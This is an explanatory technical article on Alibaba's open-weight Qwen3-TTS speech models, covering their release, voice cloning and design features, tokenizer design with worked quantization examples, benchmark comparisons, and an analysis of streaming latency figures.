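# Qwen3-TTS: Alibaba's open speech model with voice cloning

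## What did Alibaba release in January 2026?

Qwen3-TTS is a family of text-to-speech (TTS) models. The Qwen team at Alibaba Cloud released the first models on 22 January 2026. They read text aloud in ten languages. Depending on the model, users can choose from a small set of built-in voices, clone a real person's voice from about three seconds of speech, or create a new voice from a written description. Anyone can download the models for free under the Apache 2.0 open-source licence and run them on their own machine.

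The code is on GitHub, and the weights (the numbers a model learned in training) are on Hugging Face and on ModelScope, a hosting site that the team recommends to users in mainland China (Qwen, 2026). By 4 February, 6,807 GitHub users had starred the code and 824 had made their own copy of it, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Qwen3-TTS* (2026), a snapshot of the repository in an index of open-source software. People can also use the models without installing anything, through a free browser demo on Hugging Face or through Alibaba's API, which lets other programs send text and receive audio.

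### How a speech model works

Digital audio consists of tens of thousands of numbers per second, which are awkward to predict one at a time. Developers therefore use a speech tokenizer, which cuts the audio into short slices, or frames, and replaces each with one or more whole numbers called speech tokens. It picks each token from a fixed list, the codebook. In the models that Qwen released, a frame lasts 80 milliseconds, so ten seconds of speech become 125 frames. The tokenizer also turns tokens back into sound.

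Once speech is a sequence of whole numbers, a language model can handle it. A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next; chatbots produce text this way. If developers train such a network on recordings together with the words spoken in them, it learns which speech tokens tend to follow, given the text and the speech so far. Synthesis then has three steps:

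1. The software splits the written text into text tokens.
2. The language model predicts speech tokens, frame after frame, from the text and from the frames it has already produced.
3. The tokenizer's decoder turns the speech tokens into a waveform that a loudspeaker can play.

For the middle step Hu, Zhu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*, started from Qwen3, the team's family of text models.

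Those three steps don't determine whose voice the model produces, so it needs another input. For voice cloning, this is a short recording of a real person, and the model generates new speech in that person's voice. It can use either a speaker embedding, which is a list of numbers that summarises how the voice sounds, or the recording itself with its transcript. For voice design, the user instead describes a voice in words, such as "male, 17 years old, tenor range", and the model creates one to fit.

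Streaming means playback starts before the model has finished the sentence. Qwen3-TTS can also take its text in piece by piece, which suits a chatbot that is still generating its answer. The usual measure of delay is first-packet latency, the time from the request to the first playable piece of audio. Hu and colleagues report 97 milliseconds for the smaller model and 101 for the larger, on Alibaba's own engine with one request at a time.

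Two further measures turn up in almost every test of such a system. Word error rate (WER) is a check on whether the words came out right. A speech recogniser transcribes the generated audio, and the tester compares the transcript with the intended text:

WER = (substituted words + omitted words + inserted words) ÷ words in the intended text

If the recogniser gets one word wrong and misses another in a passage of 50 words, the WER is 4%. Lower is better, though the figure includes the recogniser's own mistakes and is blind to flat or odd delivery. Speaker similarity is a check on the voice. The tester computes a speaker embedding for the real recording and one for the clone, then takes the cosine of the angle between them:

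similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two embeddings, and a value of 1 means they point in the same direction. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, for instance by reading every word correctly in the wrong voice.

### The five models

Qwen released five models and one tokenizer. In the names, "12Hz" is the tokenizer's rate of 12.5 frames per second, rounded down, and "1.7B" and "0.6B" are the approximate number of parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), in billions. "Base", "CustomVoice" and "VoiceDesign" indicate what each model is for. The download sizes of the two Base models come from *Qwen3-TTS Family is Now Open Sourced*, a blog post that software developer Simon Willison published on the day of the release. The other sizes below are estimates, based on the assumption that models of the same class and numerical precision take up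 about the same space.

| Model | What it does | Follows style instructions | Download size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS-12Hz-1.7B-Base | Clones a voice from about three seconds of audio; serves as a starting point for fine-tuning | No | 4.54 GB |
| Qwen3-TTS-12Hz-1.7B-CustomVoice | Speaks in nine built-in voices | Yes | about 4.5 GB (estimate) |
| Qwen3-TTS-12Hz-1.7B-VoiceDesign | Invents a voice from a written description | Yes | about 4.5 GB (estimate) |
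| Qwen3-TTS-12Hz-0.6B-Base | Same job as the larger Base | No | 2.52 GB |
| Qwen3-TTS-12Hz-0.6B-CustomVoice | Speaks in the same nine voices | Qwen's documents disagree | about 2.5 GB (estimate) |

Fine-tuning, in the first row, means training a finished model further on a small set of new recordings, usually so that it speaks in one person's voice. Style instructions are plain-language directions such as "very happy" or "speak angrily".

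These files are small by the standards of current AI. Willison recorded himself reading the "about" page of his website and gave the recording to the browser demo, which generated audio of his voice reading Alibaba's announcement. He concluded that anyone with a web browser, or a graphics card with a few gigabytes of memory, can now clone a voice.

The smaller models are larger than their name suggests. Qwen's model cards (the description pages that go with the downloads) list a total of 0.9 billion parameters for both the 0.6B Base and the 0.6B CustomVoice. Presumably "0.6B" counts only the core language model.

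As the last row of the table shows, the sources disagree about whether the 0.6B CustomVoice model can be controlled with natural-language instructions. Qwen advertises this feature on the model card, with sample code that asks one of the voices for an angry tone. But the instruction column is blank for this model in the technical report's overview of the family and on the package page. Although this doesn't prove that the feature is missing, the 1.7B version is the safer choice for anyone who needs to direct the delivery.

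All five models support the same ten languages: Chinese, English, Japanese, Korean, German, French, Russian, Portuguese, Spanish and Italian. The nine built-in voices are not spread evenly across these languages.

| Voice | Native language | Qwen's description, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Vivian | Chinese | Young woman, bright and slightly edgy |
| Serena | Chinese | Young woman, warm and gentle |
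| Uncle_Fu | Chinese | Older man, low and mellow |
| Dylan | Chinese (Beijing dialect) | Young man, clear and natural |
| Eric | Chinese (Sichuan dialect) | Lively man from Chengdu, slightly husky |
| Ryan | English | Man with a strong rhythmic drive |
| Aiden | English | American man, sunny, clear midrange |
| Ono_Anna | Japanese | Playful woman, light and nimble |
| Sohee | Korean | Warm woman, rich in emotion |

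Five of the nine are Chinese, two of them with a regional dialect, and neither English voice is a woman's. Six of the ten languages have no native voice at all. Any of the nine can speak any of the ten languages, but Qwen recommends each speaker's native one for the best quality, so a user who wants good French or Russian has reason to clone or design a voice instead. (The technical report is no help on the number of voices. Its introduction still has the letter "x" where the count should be.)

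### The missing 25Hz models

Hu and colleagues describe ten models, of which Qwen put five online. The other five use a second tokenizer that works at 25 frames per second and rebuilds the sound differently. Three have 1.7 billion parameters (Base, CustomVoice and VoiceEditing) and two have 0.6 billion (Base and CustomVoice).

VoiceEditing is the unreleased model that users of the public models are most likely to want. It is the only one of the ten models that the family overview lists as supporting both cloning and instructions, so it should be able to copy a person's voice and then whisper a line in that voice or say it angrily. The public models offer one ability or the other. In *Custom Voices With Qwen3-TTS*, Ronacher (2026) describes wanting an unusual narrator for a game he was building with his children and finding no documented way to clone a voice and also direct it. The 25Hz branch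 also did better in Alibaba's own test of long readings, where its 1.7B CustomVoice model made fewer word errors than the 12Hz model of the same size in both Chinese and English.

Alibaba released only part of what its technical report lists as released. In the abstract, Hu and colleagues write that "we release both tokenizers and models under the Apache 2.0 license", and in the introduction they write of releasing the complete family. Only the 12Hz tokenizer and the five 12Hz models were available from the repository. Qwen wrote there only that the rest "will be released in the near future".

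Alibaba Cloud's announcement, *Qwen3-TTS Family is Now Open Sourced*, is accurate if read closely. It describes the entire "multi-codebook" series as open source, a term that covers only the 12Hz design, which uses several codebooks per frame, and not the 25Hz design, which uses one. Few readers will have noticed this qualification, and the title omits it. ComfyUI Wiki's *Alibaba Qwen Releases Qwen3-TTS* (2026), a news item on a site for users of image and audio generators, reported that the full series was completely open source.

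There is no sign that the 25Hz weights had been released by the end of October 2026. The "near future" sentence was in the repository in early February and still on the package page in May. In July, Qwen's list of its Hugging Face collections had a single Qwen3-TTS entry and no newer speech synthesis family. This is weak evidence, since the team could have added models inside that entry. Ronacher's post of 29 October is stronger evidence. He lists the kinds of model that Qwen ships as Base, CustomVoice and VoiceDesign, and he was looking for exactly the combination that VoiceEditing is supposed to provide. If it had been available, he would very probably have used it, or at least mentioned it. This evidence can't rule out a release in the five weeks between his post and early December, but that would be a late departure from what Qwen had done until then.

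Since the January release, Alibaba's speech work has moved on to models that it hosts itself. On 20 July 2026 the company launched Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS on its cloud platform. The stronger of its two versions ranked first among speech models in a public ranking run by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, according to the technology outlet 智东西's *阿里甩出“配音”神器* (2026). A month later Alibaba Cloud announced the wider Qwen-Audio-3.0 series. 凤凰网科技's *阿里Qwen-Audio-3.0语音模型上线* (2026) lists two ways to use it, the API and a subscription, and doesn't mention a download. By September Alibaba had a successor, Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS, which led another Artificial Analysis ranking according to 华尔街见闻's *全球权威AI评测平台：阿里语音合成大模型能力得分全球第一*. In late 2026 the January models were probably still the newest Qwen speech synthesisers available to download, but they were no longer Alibaba's best.

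### What is public and what is not

Besides the weights, Qwen published the inference code, which runs the trained model. The code is a Python package called qwen-tts, with one function each for the built-in voices, voice design and cloning, and a small web page that users can run on their own computer. Developers can download the tokenizer separately and use it alone to compress speech into tokens and convert them back. The repository also has code and instructions for fine-tuning. vLLM-Omni, an outside project for running such models efficiently, supported Qwen3-TTS from the first day, but initially only for generating files offline, not for serving live requests.

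Hu and colleagues trained the models on more than five million hours of speech, which Qwen did not publish. The repository also lacks the code for the main training run. "Open weights" describes Qwen3-TTS better than Alibaba's own term, "open source", because outsiders can run, inspect and adapt the models but can't rebuild them from scratch or look up whose speech was used to train them.

Outsiders can check only some of Alibaba's results. The team gives its settings for the quality tests, so anyone can repeat the ones that use public test sets on the 12Hz models. The long-reading test uses an internal set of texts, and the latency figures come from an internal version of the software on hardware that the technical report describes only as "a single typical computational resource". Outsiders can't rerun any of the tests on the 25Hz models.

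Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change, share and sell the models, including in commercial products, as long as they pass on the licence text and existing notices and mark the files they have changed. It has no clause about whose voice a user may clone, so any such limits have to come from the law or technical safeguards.

Many people have used these freedoms. In August 2026, Hugging Face counted 534,049 downloads of the 0.6B Base over the previous month and 1,343,473 of the 0.6B CustomVoice. It also listed 19 fine-tuned versions of the 0.6B Base and 29 quantized ones, which store the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on weaker hardware.

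## How does the model turn speech into tokens and back into sound?

Qwen3-TTS rebuilds audio from speech tokens, so any detail of a voice that the tokens don't carry must be added another way or is lost. Alibaba built two tokenizers that differ in how much detail they keep. The 12Hz tokenizer, which anyone can download, puts a great deal of acoustic detail into the tokens. The unreleased 25Hz tokenizer puts in much less and relies on a large neural network to fill in the sound afterwards.

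### Vector quantization

Both tokenizers begin with an encoder, a neural network that turns each slice of audio into a vector (a list of numbers). Those numbers can take any value, but a language model has to choose from a finite set of options, so the tokenizer uses vector quantization. It finds the nearest vector in a codebook learned in training and keeps only that vector's position in the codebook, which becomes the speech token. The decoder later looks up the codebook vector and uses it in place of the encoder's original. The difference between the two vectors is the quantization error.

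Adding entries to a codebook puts them closer together and so reduces the error, but the codebook soon becomes impractically long. Residual vector quantization instead uses several short codebooks in sequence. The first encodes the vector roughly, the second encodes the error left by the first, the third encodes the remaining error, and so on.

Suppose that the encoder produces the vector (6.2, 3.7) and that there are three codebooks of four entries each:

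- Codebook 1: (2, 2), (2, 6), (6, 2), (6, 6)
- Codebook 2: (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, −1), (1, 1)
- Codebook 3: (−0.5, −0.5), (−0.5, 0.5), (0.5, −0.5), (0.5, 0.5)

| Codebook | Vector to encode | Nearest entry | Token | Error left over | Length of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6.2, 3.7) | (6, 2) | 3 | (0.2, 1.7) | 1.71 |
| 2 | (0.2, 1.7) | (1, 1) | 4 | (−0.8, 0.7) | 1.06 |
| 3 | (−0.8, 0.7) | (−0.5, 0.5) | 2 | (−0.3, 0.2) | 0.36 |

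The tokens for this slice are 3, 4 and 2. The decoder adds the three entries and gets (6.5, 3.5), which is close to the original. With 12 stored entries, the tokenizer can represent 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 different vectors.

### The 12Hz tokenizer

The 12Hz tokenizer has 16 codebooks of 2,048 entries, and each frame of audio gets one token from every codebook. Its design comes from Mimi, a tokenizer that *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) introduced for a voice assistant that can listen and talk at the same time. Mimi's encoder takes in 24,000 audio samples per second and shortens the sequence in five steps, by factors of 4, 5, 6, 8 and 2. The total reduction is a factor of 1,920, which leaves 12.5 frames per second. Alibaba kept the frame rate and codebook size but doubled the number of codebooks from 8 to 16.

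Alibaba trains the first codebook to follow the content of speech and leaves the acoustic detail to the other 15, a compromise also taken from Mimi. According to the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*, tokens that carry only content aren't expressive enough, while purely acoustic tokens contain so much low-level detail that they are hard for a language model to predict, and its errors accumulate over long stretches.

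The teacher for the first codebook is WavLM, a Microsoft model that learned to represent speech from recordings without transcripts. For Mimi, WavLM converts each training recording into 50 vectors per second, which the training software averages down to 12.5 per second. Training then moves the first codebook's output closer to those vectors. WavLM uses audio from later in the recording, which isn't available in live use, but the finished tokenizer runs without WavLM. Researchers call the resulting tokens "semantic", which is an overstatement because the improvement Défossez and colleagues measured was in telling similar speech sounds apart.

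Mimi's developers initially trained the first codebook in a single residual chain to carry content, but the audio got worse. They suspected that this codebook was giving up acoustic detail in favour of content, and that the later ones had to work with the error it left. So in the final Mimi, the content codebook works in parallel with a separate chain of seven acoustic codebooks, and the decoder adds their outputs. Alibaba presumably uses the same arrangement with a chain of 15 acoustic codebooks, because Hu and colleagues cite Mimi's strategy as their basis. However, they also write that the 15 refine what the first codebook missed, which sounds more like a single chain.

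It is doubtful that this separates content cleanly from sound. In *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?*, Ballier, Saloev and colleagues (2026) predicted 68% of speech sounds correctly from the tokens of all eight Mimi codebooks, but fewer from the first codebook alone, so some of the content must be in the "acoustic" codebooks. When they replaced the first codebook's tokens with arbitrary numbers, the audio still sounded much like the original. This is less surprising than they suggest, because the other seven codebooks encode the sound independently. They also altered the last syllable of one sentence in 1,029 ways, and could recover its length from the tokens 92% of the time but its pitch only 15.5% of the time. The length result may mean little, because a longer syllable fills more frames. The pitch result in particular may not carry over to Alibaba's version, which has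 twice as many codebooks as Mimi and was trained differently.

Alibaba trained the tokenizer adversarially, which means training two networks against each other. The tokenizer encodes and rebuilds recordings, while a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the rebuilt audio from real recordings. Training rewards the tokenizer for audio that the discriminator classifies as real, and directly penalizes differences between the mel-spectrograms of the original and rebuilt audio. A mel-spectrogram charts the energy in each frequency band over time, with the bands spaced roughly as human hearing spaces them. Unlike Alibaba, Défossez and colleagues dropped this kind of penalty when they trained Mimi. Without it, automatic quality scores fell sharply, but human listeners rated the audio much higher.

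The encoder and decoder are both causal, meaning they use only the current frame and earlier ones. Once the language model has produced a frame's 16 tokens, the decoder can in principle turn them into 80 milliseconds of sound without waiting for later frames. Hu and colleagues describe the decoder as a lightweight convolutional network, a type that slides small filters along the signal. *MOSS-Audio-Tokenizer* (2026), a paper by the company MOSI.AI about a competing design, lists it as a hybrid that also has Transformer layers, the type of network behind language models.

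### The 25Hz tokenizer

The 25Hz tokenizer has a single codebook of 32,768 entries and is built on Qwen2-Audio, an earlier Alibaba model that takes audio as input and responds in text. In the first training stage, Hu and colleagues inserted the codebook partway through Qwen2-Audio's audio encoder and trained the model further on transcription. The later layers receive only what passes through the codebook, so the tokens come to carry the information needed to transcribe the words.

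The second stage adds a small decoder that rebuilds the mel-spectrogram from the tokens, and trains the whole model again. This forces the tokens to carry some information about how the speech sounded. Each frame still has only one token, so this information and the content must share its limited capacity.

The drawback appears in Alibaba's recognition test, which measures how many word errors a recogniser makes when it works from the tokens. The test used English and Chinese recordings from two public collections, Common Voice and Fleurs. The last column gives results for the best version of the S3 tokenizer from CosyVoice, another line of Alibaba speech models, for comparison.

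| Test set | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | Change | S3 tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice, English | 7.51% | 10.40% | +38% | 10.67% |
| Common Voice, Chinese | 10.73% | 14.99% | +40% | 7.29% |
| Fleurs, English | 3.07% | 4.14% | +35% | 6.58% |
| Fleurs, Chinese | 4.23% | 4.67% | +10% | 4.43% |

Hu and colleagues call this a "mild drop" in accuracy and a deliberate trade for richer sound. The trade makes sense for a speech synthesiser, but errors rise by more than a third on three of the four sets, which isn't mild. After the second stage, the tokenizer also makes more errors than S3 on both Chinese sets, with about twice as many on Common Voice.

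One token every 40 milliseconds leaves little room for the texture of a voice, so the decoder has to generate much of it. It works in two steps:

1. A Transformer trained with a method called flow matching produces a mel-spectrogram. It starts from random noise and changes it in small steps. During training, the network learned which direction to move in at each step so that the result fits the tokens.
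2. A modified version of BigVGAN, a vocoder (a network that turns mel-spectrograms into waveforms), produces the audio.

For streaming, the Transformer processes the tokens in blocks, and for each block it can use the three before it and the one after it. (The technical report gives the total as four blocks, but including the current block there are five.) BigVGAN also needs a little future audio. Playback therefore can't start until the language model has generated tokens beyond those about to be played, which is the main practical disadvantage of this design.

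### Which tokenizer compresses more?

A choice among 2,048 entries takes 11 bits, because 2¹¹ = 2,048, and a choice among 32,768 takes 15. The bitrates follow:

12Hz tokenizer: 12.5 frames × 16 tokens × 11 bits = 2,200 bits per second

25Hz tokenizer: 25 frames × 1 token × 15 bits = 375 bits per second

Documentation hosted by Mintlify lists the 12Hz tokenizer's input and output rate as 24,000 samples per second, the same as Mimi's. At the usual 16 bits per sample, uncompressed audio at that rate takes 384,000 bits per second. The table compares both tokenizers with that figure.

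| | 12Hz tokenizer | 25Hz tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 200 | 25 |
| Bits per second | 2,200 | 375 |
| Smaller than uncompressed audio by a factor of | about 175 | 1,024 |
| Size of ten seconds of speech (480,000 bytes uncompressed) | 2,750 bytes | 469 bytes |

The 12Hz tokenizer produces half as many frames as the 25Hz one, which halves the number of time steps the main language model has to process. But it uses nearly six times as many bits as the 25Hz tokenizer, and twice as many as Mimi did in its original form. In the abstract of the technical report, Hu and colleagues write that the 12Hz tokenizer "achieves extreme bitrate reduction", and Qwen repeats the phrase on the tokenizer's model card. That description is fair in comparison with uncompressed audio.

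Both tokenizers store 32,768 vectors. The 25Hz tokenizer uses one of them per frame. The 12Hz tokenizer divides its vectors into 16 codebooks of 2,048 and adds up one vector from each, which gives 2,048¹⁶, or about 10⁵³, possible combinations per frame.

These extra bits let Alibaba use a much simpler decoder. The tokens already describe the sound in detail, so the 12Hz models need neither the flow-matching step nor a separate speaker vector for the decoder. Very little of that detail is about the words. Défossez and colleagues put English speech at three or four text tokens per second, while the 12Hz models use 200 speech tokens per second.

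*CleanCodec* (Kwek, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that helps to show what information the tokens carry. The researchers encoded and rebuilt recordings of read English with Alibaba's tokenizer at 200, 100 and 50 tokens per second (16, 8 and 4 codebooks). They counted word errors against a recogniser's transcript of the original recording. UTMOS, in the last column, is a neural network's estimate of how natural listeners would find the audio, from 1 to 5.

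| Codebooks | Word error rate | Speaker similarity | UTMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.3% | 0.90 | 4.27 |
| 8 | 2.6% | 0.72 | 3.92 |
| 4 | 7.9% | 0.31 | 2.65 |

With four codebooks, a speech recogniser still gets more than 90% of words right, but the voice hardly sounds like the same person. The later codebooks therefore matter most for cloning. The test may exaggerate the decline, though. Mimi was trained on some frames with codebooks left out, and Alibaba doesn't mention doing the same. If it didn't, part of the decline comes from giving the decoder a kind of input it never saw in training.

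The same comparison suggests that 2,200 bits per second is more than necessary. Kwek and colleagues' tokenizer had the same word error rate and speaker similarity at about 940 bits per second (62.5 tokens of 15 bits each). An additional summary of the voice, stored once per recording, helps somewhat, and the tokenizer deliberately discards background noise.

Alibaba has since returned to a single codebook. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (Xiang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes the tokenizer of the hosted model that the company launched in July. It produces 12.5 tokens per second from a list of 59,049, or about 198 bits per second. A flow-matching model and a BigVGAN vocoder then rebuild the sound. The design is broadly the unreleased 25Hz one at half the frame rate, except that the flow-matching model works from the language model's internal vectors rather than the tokens, and these vectors aren't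 limited to a list of entries. Xiang and colleagues made this change because they regard a single stream of tokens as a bottleneck.

### How faithful is the rebuilt audio?

For the 12Hz tokenizer, Alibaba ran a reconstruction test on the 2,620 recordings of LibriSpeech test-clean, a standard set of English audiobook readings. The software encodes each recording, decodes the tokens, and compares the result with the original. No language model takes part, so the scores are roughly a ceiling for what Qwen3-TTS can do with a given voice. Besides UTMOS and speaker similarity, the test used two older measures, which *Self-Guidance* (2026), another paper on speech tokenizers, defines as follows:

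- PESQ compares the copy with the original and predicts how listeners would rate its quality, on a scale from about 1 to about 4.5. The wide-band version covers a larger range of frequencies than the narrow-band one.
- STOI estimates intelligibility from 0 to 1 by comparing how the loudness of the two signals rises and falls over time.

The bitrates in the table below follow from the frame rates and codebook sizes that Hu and colleagues list.

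| Tokenizer | Bits per second | PESQ, wide-band | STOI | UTMOS | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechTokenizer | 4,000 | 2.60 | 0.92 | 3.90 | 0.85 |
| X-codec | 1,000 | 2.68 | 0.86 | 4.11 | 0.84 |
| X-codec 2 | 800 | 2.43 | 0.92 | 4.13 | 0.82 |
| XY-Tokenizer | 1,000 | 2.41 | 0.91 | 3.98 | 0.83 |
| Mimi, 16 codebooks | 2,200 | 2.88 | 0.94 | 3.87 | 0.87 |
| FireRedTTS 2 | 2,200 | 2.73 | 0.94 | 3.88 | 0.87 |
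| Qwen 12Hz | 2,200 | 3.21 | 0.96 | 4.16 | 0.95 |

The 12Hz tokenizer scores best on every measure. The comparison with Mimi is the most informative because the two have the same bitrate and closely related designs. Using 16 codebooks for Mimi is legitimate because, according to *Llama-Mimi* (2025), the released version supports up to 32. Hu and colleagues' claim of "remarkable encoding efficiency" is harder to accept, since three of the six competitors use less than half the bitrate, and X-codec 2 scores only 0.03 lower on UTMOS with little more than a third of it.

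The PESQ lead over Mimi should also be treated with caution. Alibaba's training, unlike Mimi's, penalised differences from the original spectrogram. PESQ compares the copy with the original, so it favours Alibaba's tokenizer whether or not listeners would prefer it. *Beyond Fixed Frames* (2026) omits PESQ and STOI because they match perceived quality poorly. Alibaba reports no listening test for the tokenizer. The gain in speaker similarity, from 0.87 to 0.95, is better evidence and matters more for voice cloning.

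Outside tests confirm that gain. *MOSS-Audio-Tokenizer* reports almost identical results to Alibaba's on the same English recordings: 0.95 for speaker similarity, 0.96 for STOI and 3.19 for wide-band PESQ. On Chinese recordings, similarity falls to 0.88 and PESQ to 2.62, but every tokenizer in that comparison does worse on the Chinese set, so the recordings may partly explain the drop. In *RubatoCodec* (2026), Alibaba's tokenizer beats Mimi on two sets of recordings at the same 2,200 bits per second. Its similarity scores are 0.94 and 0.95, against Mimi's 0.85 and 0.86, and it has less than half the character errors.

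However, Alibaba's tokenizer is no longer clearly the best. MOSI.AI's tokenizer matches its English similarity at 2,000 bits per second and has higher PESQ scores in both languages, but it has 1.6 billion parameters, about eight times as many. All three outside comparisons come from papers that introduce a competing tokenizer, so their authors have little reason to favor Alibaba's.

The technical report gives no comparable figures for the 25Hz tokenizer and no recognition test results for the 12Hz one, so Alibaba's results don't show which preserves speech better. They also don't entirely support Qwen's claim on the model card that the 12Hz tokenizer "fully preserves" paralinguistic information (such as laughter or tone of voice) and the acoustic environment. A similarity of 0.95 is high but short of full preservation, and clean audiobook readings contain little laughter or background sound.

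## How does it start speaking while the text is still arriving?

Qwen3-TTS uses a dual-track design, in which it takes in text and generates speech at the same time. A chatbot's user can therefore start hearing an answer before the chatbot has finished writing it.

### Two tracks

The main network, called the backbone, runs once per frame, so once for every 80 milliseconds of speech. Each time, its input combines the next text token with the 16 speech tokens of the previous frame. The model then produces the new frame in two stages:

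1. The backbone predicts the token for the first codebook, the one that mainly follows the content of the speech.
2. A smaller network, the multi-token prediction (MTP) module, predicts the tokens for the other 15 codebooks, which hold the acoustic detail.

The decoder can now turn the frame into sound, and the 16 tokens become part of the input for the next step.

This division saves a lot of work because the backbone runs 12.5 times per second of speech, instead of the 200 it would need to predict every token itself. The MTP module runs 15 times in a row to produce its 15 tokens, although its name suggests that it produces them all at once, according to PyPI's *Faster Qwen3-TTS*, the page of an outside package that speeds up the models. The order matters because the later codebooks correct errors left by earlier ones. The module can take longer than the backbone, even though it has 5 layers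 and the backbone has 28. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robots, the unoptimised 0.6B model needed 330 milliseconds per frame, of which the MTP module took 190 and the backbone 75.

For example, the sentence "The train leaves at nine." might become six text tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop, and last 1.6 seconds, or 20 frames, when spoken.

| Step | Text token in | Speech tokens in | Frame out | Sound covered |
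|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | none yet | 1 | 0 to 80 ms |
| 2 | train | frame 1 | 2 | 80 to 160 ms |
| 3 | leaves | frame 2 | 3 | 160 to 240 ms |
| 4 | at | frame 3 | 4 | 240 to 320 ms |
| 5 | nine | frame 4 | 5 | 320 to 400 ms |
| 6 | . | frame 5 | 6 | 400 to 480 ms |
| 7 to 20 | filler | the previous frame | 7 to 20 | 480 ms to 1.6 s |
| 21 | filler | frame 20 | end marker | none |

*VoiceChat-TTS* (Casanova, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar NVIDIA model that pads its text track with filler, and Qwen3-TTS presumably does too.

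In this scheme, the model receives text faster than it speaks it. After six steps it has the whole sentence, while the speech has probably only reached "train". But the model produces the first frame when it has received only "The", so it has to choose how to say the opening before it knows how the sentence ends.

Users who already have the full text can avoid this. Alibaba's Python package can either read all the text first or feed in one text token per step. By default, it reads everything first for built-in and designed voices and goes step by step for cloning. On an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, the first sound took about 159 milliseconds either way, according to the PyPI page.

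Live text can also arrive too slowly. A server that completes a step in 25 milliseconds can use 40 text tokens per second, and some chatbots produce fewer. VoxServe (2026), which announces a serving system for speech models, describes scheduling rules meant to keep playback smooth when a request's text is incomplete.

### Alibaba's latency figures

The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* gives the following times to the first packet of audio. The real-time factor is computing time divided by the length of the audio, so a value below 1 means the model generates speech faster than it plays.

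| Model | First packet, 1 request | 3 requests | 6 requests | Real-time factor, 1 request | 6 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12Hz, 0.6B | 97 ms | 179 ms | 299 ms | 0.288 | 0.434 |
| 12Hz, 1.7B | 101 ms | 195 ms | 333 ms | 0.313 | 0.463 |
| 25Hz, 0.6B | 138 ms | 260 ms | 481 ms | 0.234 | 0.709 |
| 25Hz, 1.7B | 150 ms | 284 ms | 523 ms | 0.253 | 0.725 |

With a single request, the smaller 12Hz model starts speaking only 4 milliseconds sooner than the larger one. The 25Hz models take longer to start, but with a single request they then generate speech slightly faster than the 12Hz models. They lose that advantage with six simultaneous requests, mainly because their decoder takes 147 milliseconds per packet, compared with 5 for the 12Hz decoder.

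The 25Hz models start slowly because their decoder looks one block ahead. A block is eight tokens, or 320 milliseconds of speech, so the language model must generate 16 tokens before any sound comes out. The vocoder's own look-ahead shortens the first packet by 130 milliseconds, to about 190 milliseconds of sound.

Alibaba's numbers for the 12Hz models don't quite fit together. The technical report defines a 12Hz packet as four frames, or 320 milliseconds of speech. It also lists, for the 1.7B model, 21 milliseconds of language-model time and 4 milliseconds of decoding per packet. The real-time factor should then be:

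(21 + 4) ÷ 320 = 0.078

The published figure is four times as high, and matches a packet of one frame:

(21 + 4) ÷ 80 = 0.313

One might conclude that the first packet holds only 80 milliseconds of sound. The start-up times point the other way. If 21 milliseconds is the time per frame, subtracting four frames from the language model's share of the first-packet time (97 of the 101 milliseconds) leaves the time it needs to get going. The same sum for the 25Hz model of that size uses 16 tokens at 7 milliseconds each:

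12Hz: 97 − (4 × 21) = 13 ms

25Hz: 125 − (16 × 7) = 13 ms

The two also agree at three requests (94 milliseconds each) and nearly agree at six (200 and 206). With a one-frame first packet, the 12Hz model would need 76 milliseconds to start at one request and the 25Hz model 13, a difference that is hard to explain when their backbones are the same size.

So the first packet very probably contains 320 milliseconds of sound, and the column Alibaba labels as language-model time per packet gives the time per frame. If the 4 milliseconds of decoding cover all four frames, the real-time factor should be about 0.275, slightly better than the published one. Playback has a comfortable margin, since the next 320 milliseconds of speech take about 88 milliseconds to produce.

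An outside measurement supports this reading. Casanova and colleagues noted that Alibaba had named no GPU, and timed the 1.7B model on an RTX A6000, a workstation card. The model took 15.4 milliseconds to predict a frame and 4.9 to decode it, for a total of 20.3, compared with Alibaba's 25. They had rewritten parts of the decoder for speed, so most users will probably get slower times.

The four-frame packet also weakens the claim in Qwen's README, which Ecosyste.ms copied in February, that the model can output the first packet "immediately after a single character is input". One text token is enough for the first frame, but four frames take four steps, and by then the model would normally have taken in "The train leaves at".

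Alibaba measured latency under favourable conditions. It used an internal version of vLLM, a program for running language models efficiently, and compiled the decoder in advance to cut overhead. The latency figure includes only language-model time and decoding time, not network delay or the chatbot's delay before its first word.

### What users of the public models get

Alibaba's own Python package doesn't stream audio. Its functions return a complete waveform, so playback can't begin until the model has finished the clip. Qwen correctly marks all five models as supporting streaming, but the PyPI page lists streaming as missing from the official code, so users need other software for it.

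The main option is vLLM-Omni, an outside project that could only generate files when Qwen3-TTS came out. By 9 February it could serve live requests, but version 0.14.0 still didn't stream the audio, according to VoxServe. The *vLLM-Omni Technical Report* (October 2026) describes audio streaming, which the project now supports, and a WebSocket (a two-way connection that stays open) that accepts text in pieces.

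It is less clear how small those pieces can usefully be. When lishunyang12 (2026), a contributor, proposed the WebSocket in February, the plan was to collect text until a sentence was complete and then synthesise it. This would help with long answers, but the audio still couldn't start until the first sentence was complete. The October report describes each piece as an update to a running request, which may allow an earlier start. VoxServe has supported incremental text since February. Alibaba's paid service also supports it, according to Qwen's *Stream TTS in real time*, but its audio has to travel over the internet.

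On Nvidia H200 data-centre GPUs, vLLM-Omni has much lower latency than Alibaba's published figures. The table gives median times to first sound for complete English sentences. The default setup uses two GPUs, while the optional one-GPU setup merges the decoder with the language-model stage.

| Requests at once | Built-in voice, two GPUs | Built-in voice, one GPU | Cloning, two GPUs | Cloning, one GPU |
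|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5 ms | 15.3 ms | 37.7 ms | 24.9 ms |
| 8 | 26.6 ms | 20.3 ms | 48.6 ms | 30.8 ms |
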